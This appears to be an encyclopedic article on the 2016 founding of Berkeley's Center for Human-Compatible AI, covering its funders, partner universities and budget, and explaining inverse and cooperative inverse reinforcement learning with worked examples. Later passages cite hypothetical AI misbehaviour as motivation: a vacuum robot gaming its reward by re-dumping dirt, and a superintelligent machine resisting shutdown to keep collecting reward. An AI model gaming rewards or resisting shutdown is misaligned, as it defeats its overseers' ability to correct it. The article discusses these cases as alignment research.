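# The August 2016 launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI: partner universities and initial reception

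## The announcement and its background

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems beneficial to people. Its home is the University of California, Berkeley, which announced it in late August 2016. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, led the center. He shared formal responsibility for the project with seven co-principal investigators at Berkeley, Cornell University and the University of Michigan. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of the money, about $5.5 million.

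Berkeley announced the center in a press release. This account relies on reports of that release rather than its text, and the reports differ by a day on the date. CHAI's news page lists the Berkeley News article about the launch under Monday 29 August 2016. Carmichael also gave the day as Monday in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, an undated interview for the online magazine Inverse. Khan (2016), in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, wrote in the Los Angeles Times of Wednesday 31 August that Berkeley had unveiled the center "a day earlier", which would be Tuesday. Monday 29 August is better supported because the center's own listing and Carmichael's article agree on the day.

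One of the earliest reports is *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 31 August by TerraSwarm, a research center that also funded work by Pieter Abbeel, one of the Berkeley co-principal investigators. It repeats a statement from Berkeley's article, in which Russell argued that AI systems must stay under human control even if their abilities come to exceed ours, and that for this "we need cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions." A formal proof here is a mathematical demonstration that a system will stay within stated bounds. It gives a stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only the situations that the testers thought to try. Russell had acknowledged the difficulty of this goal in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), where he called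 the aim of "provably aligned" AI deliberately provocative because human values may always remain somewhat mysterious.

Khan reported that the center would study how to build human values into the design of AI and would develop a mathematical framework for beneficial systems. Russell told her that he was mainly interested in long-term questions. In *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, an article for Cornell, Steele (2016) wrote that the systems at issue may someday control critical infrastructure and provide essential services to billions of people. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that had funded some of his earlier work, that the research was at a very early stage and that he hoped to recruit doctoral students and postdocs (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

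### Stuart Russell

Russell, a British-American computer scientist, studied physics at Oxford and then did graduate work in computer science at Stanford. His research there led him to a puzzle about rational decision-making. A perfectly rational agent would have to compare every possible course of action over the entire future, which no computer can do. Russell therefore studied the shortcuts real agents take. A chess program, for example, looks a dozen moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. A person plans a trip in large steps ("book a flight", "take a taxi") and works out the smaller movements on the way. By 2015, according to Quanta Magazine, Russell had written more than 200 papers and founded Berkeley's Center for Intelligent Systems.

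Russell is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google. The first edition, in 1994, already had a section titled "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine that he included it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking much about the question, probably because success looked too far off. Taylor et al. (2016) opened a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, with a version of the question from a later edition of the textbook.

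The textbook mattered to the launch because much of the research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, happened outside university computer science in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, surveyed the area that year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a few organizations concentrated on the risks of advanced AI, but their staff overlapped little with people who had substantial experience in mainstream AI. Mainstream researchers had little incentive to take up the subject.

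Russell belonged to both groups. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) says he seemed more focused on reducing these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic its staff knew of. This assessment should carry limited weight because the funder was explaining its own grant, but Russell's standing in the field does not depend on it. Researchers who had learned AI from his book could disagree with him about the risks, but they could not easily treat him as an outsider who misunderstood the technology.

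### Value alignment

The reports of the launch describe the center's subject as value alignment, which means making an AI system's behavior serve what people actually want. The difficulty starts with the way AI researchers define a good decision. In the usual account, a machine has a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome *s* according to how desirable it is. The machine then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

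EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell observed that AI researchers had worked hard on estimating the probabilities and finding the best action, but had treated *U* as something supplied from outside, as economists and statisticians also do. "Being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions," he wrote, because a machine could be extremely good at maximizing and still act disastrously if *U* omitted something people cared about.

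The stock example is a machine whose *U* counts only paper clips. It turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips, which scores very highly on *U*. Russell gave Quanta Magazine a household example, in which a domestic robot finds the children hungry and the fridge empty, so it cooks the cat. At the time of the launch, he told Khan about King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted exactly, and who starved because his food turned to gold too. Since people are bad at stating their objectives, Russell wanted machines to learn those objectives, in part by watching what people do.

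He did not think this would be easy. In the Edge essay he described people as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, with values that vary from place to place. No one knew how much more dangerous a small error in *U* might become as machines grew more capable. When Quanta Magazine asked about conflicts between people's values, he suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing, but said this could also be difficult.

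Some critics held that AI would pose no danger to humanity for centuries, so the work could wait. Russell replied with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who declared that no one would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a fair warning against relying on an expert's "never", but it doesn't show when advanced AI will arrive. Russell also gave a reason for starting early that doesn't depend on that date: household robots and self-driving cars would have to share a good part of human values in any case, and buyers would abandon a product that got them badly wrong.

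### The open letter and Elon Musk's grants

In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University did almost all the work called AI safety. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them that year.

The subject reached a much larger group of researchers in January 2015, when Russell drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge University institute, announced the letter on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), when it had over 70 signatories. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted a longer document of research priorities to accompany the letter.

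The prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, include all three co-founders of DeepMind; the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun; and Bart Selman of Cornell, who became one of CHAI's co-principal investigators. When AI Magazine reprinted the letter in 2015, its editors counted nearly 7,000 signatures. The institute gives an undated total of over 8,000.

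Signing the letter committed researchers to little. It did not claim that AI threatened human survival. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" alongside the hope of eradicating disease and poverty, and included economics and law among the relevant fields. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading AI researchers accepted safety as a proper research topic, but much weaker evidence that they shared Russell's concern about machines more capable than people.

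On 15 January 2015, within days of the letter, CSER (2015) reported that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla Motors and SpaceX, had given $10 million for a program of research grants, which the Future of Life Institute would run. Musk said he gave the money because the leading AI researchers who signed the letter thought that safety was important, and he agreed with them.

Nearly 300 applicants entered the first round. The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Roughly $6 million of this came from Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff concluded that promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. One award went to a joint project of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. Oxford University put the award at £1 million in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) and expected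 it to make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest of its kind in the world.

Three of the other winners later came together in CHAI, and their projects had little in common:

- Russell proposed to have AI systems learn what people want while allowing for human limitations. People have not cured cancer, his summary noted, but a machine should not infer from this that they do not care about it.
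- Selman planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to predict whether AI could go far beyond human level and how quickly.
- Michael Wellman of Michigan set out to study how automated trading might destabilize financial markets.

Open Philanthropy's staff described the round as an opportunity for early-stage field-building, which is funding intended to create a lasting research community. By that standard the round had a weakness, which Open Philanthropy described in its own review. The organizers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that such small sums, relative to the work of applying, had helped deter some strong proposals from leading institutions. It also thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented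 among the winners.

### Open Philanthropy's priority for 2016

By mid-2016 the AI safety field had grown but was still small. AI Impacts estimated that spending had risen to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had programs explicitly about AI safety, though it attached caveats to all of its figures. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on technical research questions, appeared in June. The Timelines wiki ranks it as a landmark in its *Timeline of AI safety*.

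Open Philanthropy had meanwhile made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the year, as Karnofsky (2016) stated on 6 May in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main commitment was staff time. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to draft the research priorities for the open letter, would work on the area full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would give it much of their time. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky warned that large grants might not follow that year, since the main goal was to prepare for later ones.

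The reasoning came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the movement, as did most of the organizations already working on AI risk. The grantmaker judged causes by their importance, by how much others neglected them, and by whether extra money and effort could achieve anything. On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he considered the stakes so high that even a small probability mattered.

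His biggest reservation had been tractability. He had reasoned that by the time transformative AI arrived, its methods would be so different from current ones that early technical work would probably be useless. He changed his mind for two reasons. If such AI might arrive within 20 years, the methods of 2016 were more likely to still be relevant, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems were worth working on immediately, regardless of when it arrived. He also argued that even if none of the early research proved useful, funding it would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. Much of the case for an academic center rests on this last argument, which is hard to test because a funder can count new researchers long before anyone can tell whether they have reduced a risk.

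Karnofsky published his doubts along with the argument. He worried that effective altruists and his closest advisers formed an "echo chamber", and that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated news stories and premature regulation. To check the first worry, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, making a particular effort to reach skeptics, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers it spoke to seemed broadly supportive, but most had not spent much time on the question. A few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk.

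Karnofsky said the grants he expected to consider included support for academic centers. According to Open Philanthropy, it had already talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and they began to discuss a new center at Berkeley in concrete terms once AI risk had become a priority.

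## The three universities and the money

The grant that came out of these talks went to one university, while the center's researchers came from three. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy named seven people besides Russell, with the posts they held in 2016:

| University | Member | Post in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel | Associate professor of computer science |
| Berkeley | Anca Dragan | Assistant professor of computer science |
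| Berkeley | Tom Griffiths | Professor of psychology and cognitive science |
| Cornell | Bart Selman | Professor of computer science |
| Cornell | Joseph Halpern | Professor of computer science |
| Michigan | Michael Wellman | Professor of computer science |
| Michigan | Satinder Singh Baveja | Professor of computer science |

### What the seven brought

The launch gave a name and a budget to work that Abbeel and Dragan were already doing with Russell at Berkeley. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), the center's account of its first four years, lists a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" that Russell and Dragan taught there in spring 2016. They had also written a paper with Abbeel and a doctoral student, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot serves a person's goals without knowing them at the start.

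Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, was the only one of the seven from outside computer science. His field mattered to Russell's plan for machines to learn what people want by watching them, because people often act against their own goals. Cognitive scientists study how people make mistakes, and a machine would need some account of this to infer that someone who lost a chess game did not want to lose.

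At Michigan, Baveja worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It maximizes whatever the reward measures, so a badly chosen reward leads directly to the value alignment problem. Wellman's study of automated trading, which the Future of Life Institute had funded the year before, dealt with many machines interacting in a market.

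The two Cornell members worked on decisions under uncertainty. Steele illustrated the subject with a self-driving car stuck behind a slower one, which has to decide whether overtaking is worth the risk. The case fits the expected-utility formula for a machine's decisions. Suppose that overtaking saves time worth *g*, that it leads to a crash with probability *p*, and that a crash costs *L*. If staying behind scores zero, then:

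EU(overtake) = (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

The car should overtake only when *p* is smaller than *g* / (*g* + *L*).

Halpern told Steele that part of the answer to uncertainty is more data, because a computer with lots of data can estimate probabilities well. In the example, more data helps the car estimate *p*. Crash statistics cannot settle *L*, which depends on how much weight the car gives to each person's injuries. Steele also raised this difficulty, asking whether a car should protect its owner at the expense of other drivers. The article suggests that some of the data could describe human behavior, in line with Russell's proposal that robots learn how people decide by observing them. That might reveal something about *L* if people's driving reflects what they care about.

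Selman saw the work as urgent because companies and institutions were already using such systems. He wanted to make sure that robots "actually know about human ethics and human values." Steele added that Selman had recently worked on a project, funded by Elon Musk, to make self-driving cars safer. This does not match the summary of Selman's 2015 award from the Musk-funded program, which was for work on the limits of AI's abilities. Either Musk's money also supported other work by Selman, or the article's description is simplified.

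Cornell's article also said that the university's researchers would begin by collaborating with Berkeley and Michigan, and that the team expected to add experts in economics, philosophy and the social sciences "soon". Some of this happened. In spring 2020 Russell taught a graduate course with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv, mainly about how to make decisions on behalf of many people. But the core of the center hardly grew. It had eight faculty investigators at the launch, and Russell counted nine in September 2020, plus 18 professors with the looser status of affiliate.

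### What the partnership committed anyone to

It is unclear how much of the $5.5 million, if any, left Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to Berkeley alone. It described the seven as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" without distinguishing between the two roles, so the title of co-principal investigator is limited evidence that a researcher's university received money. The grant page does not assign any of the money to Cornell or Michigan, or specify how much time anyone there had to give. Steele's article does not mention any funding for Cornell either. The partners may well have received something, since universities often share grants through subcontracts that they do not publicize.

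There is slightly more evidence about how the universities divided the work. Russell called CHAI a "multi-site research center" with its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. Later in the same report, he called the branches "satellite groups" and left their work out of the list of the center's main results. Of the 20 papers on that list, Dragan is named as an author on 14, Abbeel on six and Griffiths on one. Because the list covers only work at the headquarters, it doesn't show how much the Cornell and Michigan groups produced, but the omission of their work suggests that they ran their own research and that Berkeley did not keep track of it.

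Students' training was also concentrated in Berkeley. Russell named himself, Dragan, Abbeel and Andrew Critch, a researcher who joined after the launch, as the faculty advisers to the center's students. The students shared a building with the rest of Berkeley's AI laboratory until the pandemic.

Griffiths had moved to Princeton University by the end of 2019, while the other six still held posts at the universities they had represented at the launch. He remained on CHAI's faculty, and Tania Lombrozo, also of Princeton, joined the faculty as well. But Russell's 2020 report did not count Princeton as a branch. Membership evidently belonged to the individual researcher, and a professor could keep it after moving to another university without the center reporting a new agreement between institutions.

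### The budget

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant of $5,555,550 over five years averages $1.11 million a year, enough to cover 56 to 74 percent of the first-year budget but only about 16 percent of the later one. If the center spent the grant at the first-year rate, the money would run out within four years.

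The grant was nonetheless large for its field. In September 2016, Inside Philanthropy's article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called it Open Philanthropy's biggest grant in the area so far and traced the money to the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. One year's share of the grant equals about a sixth of AI Impacts' estimate of total spending on AI safety in 2016.

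Russell had other sources of money, and he had applied for one more:

| Funder | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation | About $1.5 million | 10 years | $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | About $340,000 | Not stated | – |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | About $280,000 | Not stated | – |
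| National Science Foundation (application pending) | $7 million to $10 million | 10 years | $0.7 million to $1 million |

The total of these sums overstates the center's founding budget, because the Leverhulme, Future of Life and defense money supported Russell's own research and that of his students. Open Philanthropy understood that he had already committed most of that money or soon would. Its staff also understood that Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding, and they knew of no one else likely to provide it soon. If the grantmaker's own account is right, the center would not have opened in 2016 without the grant.

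The National Science Foundation application was for an Expedition grant, which Open Philanthropy described as very competitive. That grant and Open Philanthropy's money would together have provided roughly $1.8 million to $2.1 million a year, about enough for the center Russell first had in mind. But final proposals were due in January 2017 and a decision would take at least a few more months, so Open Philanthropy set the size of its own grant without waiting. Russell wrote in 2020 that CHAI was funded primarily by gifts from organizations and individuals, so the National Science Foundation did not become its main supporter.

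### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a center

Open Philanthropy funded a center, rather than particular research projects as the Future of Life Institute had done in 2015, because it wanted to bring more people into AI safety. Researchers curious about the subject would have a place to learn about and discuss it, and some might then make it their career. Those already working on safety could spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Five years of support would help Russell recruit, since doctoral students need to know that the money will last.

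Its staff also had a historical argument. They were partway through a study of how philanthropists build academic fields, and their impression was that successful efforts very commonly included new academic centers. But the grant page gives no figures for failed efforts, and if those founded centers just as often, the pattern would not be evidence that centers help.

CHAI's later record gives some support to the argument about recruitment. By Russell's count, attendance at its annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, says that the center was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in the 2020–21 academic year. The admissions committee for Berkeley's AI laboratory, which included several of the center's own investigators, also noticed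 more applicants who mentioned CHAI, but Russell did not give numbers for this.

It is harder to say how many of these people would have worked on safety anyway. In his report, Russell takes pride in former students including Dorsa Sadigh, who became a professor at Stanford, and Jaime Fisac, who became one at Princeton. Sadigh came to CHAI from another professor's lab and finished her doctorate in 2017, so she had little time to benefit from the new center. Fisac's interest began in Russell's 2016 course, before the launch. Rohin Shah is a clearer case, because he was studying the theory of programming languages and switched to AI safety when he joined CHAI in 2017. He later accepted a research post at DeepMind.

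### The forecast

Open Philanthropy had begun attaching numerical predictions to its grants so that it could check its judgment later. For CHAI, it recorded a 50 percent chance that after two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers considered reasonably good.

Both parts of the prediction had to come true, so Open Philanthropy must have thought each at least 50 percent likely. If they were independent and equally likely, each had a chance of about 71 percent, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. They were probably linked, though, because a center with a good reputation can raise money more easily. The spending target was also well above the grant's average of $1.11 million a year, so CHAI would have to find other donors or use up the grant early to reach it.

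It is unclear how Open Philanthropy scored the prediction when the two years ended in August 2018. The available evidence suggests that it came true or came close. The center's 2019 budget was around $3 million, although that does not show what it was spending in August 2018. It is also unclear from the forecast whether spending by an outside body on the center's behalf would count. Open Philanthropy had been paying a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), to support CHAI since July 2017.

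The most direct evidence of CHAI's reputation dates from 2017, when Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy recommended the center to individual donors. He reported that a leading machine learning conference had chosen one of its papers, "Inverse Reward Design", for an oral presentation. He knew of no other AI safety paper that mainstream academics had received so well. Founders Pledge later credited CHAI's faculty with a "very strong reputation", but this adds little evidence because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and named Dewey as the expert it deferred to.

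Even a definite result would not have said much about Open Philanthropy's judgment. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explained that the organization measures accuracy with the Brier score. For a single prediction this is (*p* − *Y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way:

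(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

A single 50 percent forecast is informative only as part of a group, when readers can check whether about half of the events given that chance happened. By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, except that events it had called at least 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Prieto warned that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. This matters for a phrase like "reasonably good reputation", which leaves much to the scorer's judgment.

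### Later grants

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the center, recommending $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates this award to November 2019 in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The full renewal came in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. It now stands at $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than double the original rate. Open Philanthropy expected the increase to let CHAI expand its research and student training.

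The center also received support through BERI, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, after professors and students persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff that the center was short of engineering help. It gave another $705,000 for more of the same work and two years of general support. It later added $1,126,160, mostly to build the center a computing cluster, and initially recommended another $500,000 for interns. Separately, the Berkeley laboratory of Dragan, one of the founding members, received $775,000.

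In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no other donor likely to support the center on this scale, and six years later no other donor had done so. According to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page on EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Open Philanthropy had given more than $17.1 million by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, wrote that gifts from "independent donors" supported the center. There were several donors, but Open Philanthropy gave about 95 percent of the money in those totals.

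## The research the center promised

Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center "may focus on", but its grant page contains no detailed research plan. Russell described his aim to reporters just as broadly. He told Khan that he wanted to design AI systems "so that you are guaranteed to be happy with the outcomes", and that useful software or devices would be a bonus. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had given a more exact version of the idea in June, two months before the launch. The paper's acknowledgments list the center as a source of support.

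Alongside King Midas, the paper cites an everyday example of a badly chosen objective from Russell's textbook. A designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, and the robot collects the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Rewarding a clean floor instead would prevent this, but the robot could then do well by keeping people out of the room. Russell doubts that such fixes can ever succeed. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains that, in his view, nobody can fit every goal and exception into a reward function with the right weights, or even know what the right weights are.

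Russell (2016) argued in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that people could not rely on switching off a superintelligent machine the way they can unplug a vacuum cleaner. The machine would be intelligent enough to foresee this and would have a reason to prevent it, because it collects no reward while it is off.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Russell's alternative was to have the machine infer the objective. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the behavior and trying to extract the reward function. Andrew Ng and Russell proposed three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, assuming that the behavior was optimal.

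Even optimal behavior rarely shows for certain what someone wants. A woman who drives to work along the coast every day may like the view, or the road may be quicker. A reward function that gives zero to everything also fits her behavior, because under it no route is worse than any other. Seeing the same person in different situations helps. If roadworks slow the coast road and she still takes it, speed is probably not the reason. The year after the launch, Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have done, she demonstrates what she wanted. The goal is to keep the number of surprises as low as possible. Singh was one of CHAI's two Michigan members.

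Some methods handle the remaining doubt with probabilities, in four steps:

1. List the reward functions the person might have, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each one, state how likely a person with that reward function would be to take each possible action.
3. Observe what the person does.
4. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the reward functions that made the action likely, and lower the others.

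An invented example shows the arithmetic. A machine has two equally likely guesses about a person's taste in fruit. If she prefers apples, she picks an apple from the bowl with probability 0.9. If she prefers oranges, she picks an apple with probability 0.2. The machine sees her pick an apple:

P(prefers apples | apple) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

So a single choice raises the probability that she prefers apples from 50 percent to about 82 percent. Now suppose that people choose almost at random, so that the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45:

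P(prefers apples | apple) = (0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.55

The machine now learns very little from the same apple. To pass 82 percent, it would have to see her pick eight more apples than oranges, and someone who did prefer apples would take 80 choices on average to reach that difference.

Overestimating how reliably people choose is also risky. If the machine assumed that nobody ever picks the wrong fruit, the probabilities would be 1 and 0, and one orange picked up by accident would permanently rule out the true answer. The result therefore depends heavily on the model of how people choose, which the designers have to supply or the machine has to learn from another source.

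### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in a robot that watches people and adopts the goals it infers. First, a robot that watched people in the morning could learn to want coffee for itself, which would not help them. Second, watching is a poor way to learn, because someone making coffee efficiently does not stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

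Their solution was a game between a human and a robot. At the start, chance fixes the state of the world, *s*, and a parameter, *θ*, which represents what the human wants. Only the human sees *θ*, though both players know how likely each value was. In every round both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward:

reward = *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; *θ*)

Here *h* is the human's action and *m* is the robot's. The world then moves to a new state and the next round begins. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, where later rounds may count for less.

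This differs from imitation because the human and the robot share a reward. The robot always tries to get the human as much reward as possible, and it gets better at this as it learns about *θ*. The human also gains when the robot learns, so she has a reason to teach it, and nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

In the paper's main example, the two make office supplies. Each paper clip is worth *θ* to the human and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and not one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to act this way would conclude from two staples only that *θ* is somewhere below 0.5. It would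 make 90 staples:

90 × 0.51 = 45.9

If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally, and makes 50 of each:

50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 50

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that the best demonstration sometimes differs from what an expert would do alone. This is a problem for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people behave as if no robot were watching.

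They also ran a simulation in which a human player steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The robot then had to act alone, starting from a random square. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot learned the rewards more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that scored as well as possible. The robot did best when its model of the human allowed for some mistakes. It learned nothing when the model assumed purely random behavior, as in the fruit example, while under a model of perfect behavior too many different preferences led to the same path.

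An algorithm played the human, so no real person took part. Peer reviewers for NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that published the paper, found the model novel and potentially useful, but one wanted experiments with real data before believing it worked in practice. Another thought the submitted proof of one theorem was either wrong or unclear.

That theorem turns the game into a problem for a single planner, which is much easier to solve than a general two-player problem but still hard. At each step, the planner must choose what the human would do for every possible value of *θ*. With three actions and ten values of *θ*, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, before counting the robot's options. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact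 that the human already knows *θ*. Their method could handle larger problems and no longer required the human to be rational.

### The four topics on the grant page

Open Philanthropy's list goes well beyond this game, and much of it concerns things that the game assumes away.

The most practical topic is inverse reinforcement learning from several sources, such as text and video. Libraries and film archives record far more human behavior than a household robot could ever see, but they are harder to interpret. A crime novelist describes murders without recommending them, so a machine has to separate what writers report from what they approve of. This kind of learning also lacks the advantage of deliberate teaching, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had just demonstrated, because almost nobody writes or films to teach a robot.

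The list also includes objectives that depend on terms like "health" and "death", which people have only partly defined and a machine can only partly observe. A robot nurse could estimate a patient's health better by taking more measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure. But if the people it serves disagree about whether someone is dead when the brain has stopped working and the heart still beats, more measurements would not settle the question. In the 2016 game the human knows *θ* exactly, whereas someone who has not decided what she means by "death" has no exact *θ* for the robot to discover.

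Another topic is the structure of human values, including the effects of people's inconsistency and limited powers of calculation. Suppose someone picks apples over oranges, oranges over pears, and pears over apples. No utility function *U* can describe these choices, because it would have to satisfy

*U*(apple) > *U*(orange) > *U*(pear) > *U*(apple)

A machine can treat one of the three choices as a mistake, but it cannot tell which one from the choices alone. Griffiths's field, cognitive science, could help with this. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), an early example of this work, combines the cooperative game with cognitive models of people.

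The remaining topic covers conceptual questions about what an ideal value system would be like, whether values stay stable over the long term, and how to make tradeoffs among people. The 2016 game has one human whose *θ* never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending it to a robot that serves a group with competing objectives, but did not attempt this.

Watching people more closely would not solve the group version on its own. Suppose Ann wants a warm room and Ben wants a cool one. If Ann is rational, she will make the same choices whether a warm room is worth 1 to her and a cool one 0, or a warm room is worth 10 and a cool one 0. But if a cool room is worth 2 to Ben and a warm one 0, a robot that adds up their utilities will choose the cool room in the first case and the warm room in the second. Somebody has to decide how to compare Ann's numbers with Ben's, and that is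 a moral question. In 2026, the IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, still described the focus on individual preferences as a problem for current ways of aligning AI models (IEAI, 2026).

### What a proof could guarantee

Russell had called for formal proofs at the launch, but he also warned Khan that people do not always act in line with their values. This makes such proofs harder, because any proof that a machine will learn what people want has to assume something about how people behave.

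In the fruit example, a mathematician could prove that the machine will become almost certain of the truth if it watches for long enough. The proof holds only if people really do pick apples with probability 0.9 or 0.2. Suppose that the woman prefers apples but they are on a high shelf, so she takes one only half the time. After 20 choices, ten of them apples, the machine's odds that she prefers apples are

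(0.9 / 0.2)¹⁰ × (0.1 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.003 to 1

The machine now assigns more than 99 percent probability to the wrong answer, and further observation will raise that figure. The proof is valid but relies on a false assumption about people.

The theorems in the 2016 paper left this gap open. They covered how hard the game is to solve, how a robot should act on what it has learned, and why teaching can work better than expert demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming both players to follow an agreed strategy was "clearly infeasible in reality", and presented machines that "provably converge to the right purpose" as a goal.

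Disagreement between people also limits what can be proved. A proof could establish that a machine follows a given rule for weighing Ann's comfort against Ben's, but not that the rule is fair. Formal proof looks more promising for narrow properties that do not depend on understanding anyone's wishes, such as a speed limit for a robot arm when a person is nearby. Such proofs would be valuable, but they would fall far short of guaranteeing that people will be happy with the outcomes.

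### Russell's remarks in October 2026

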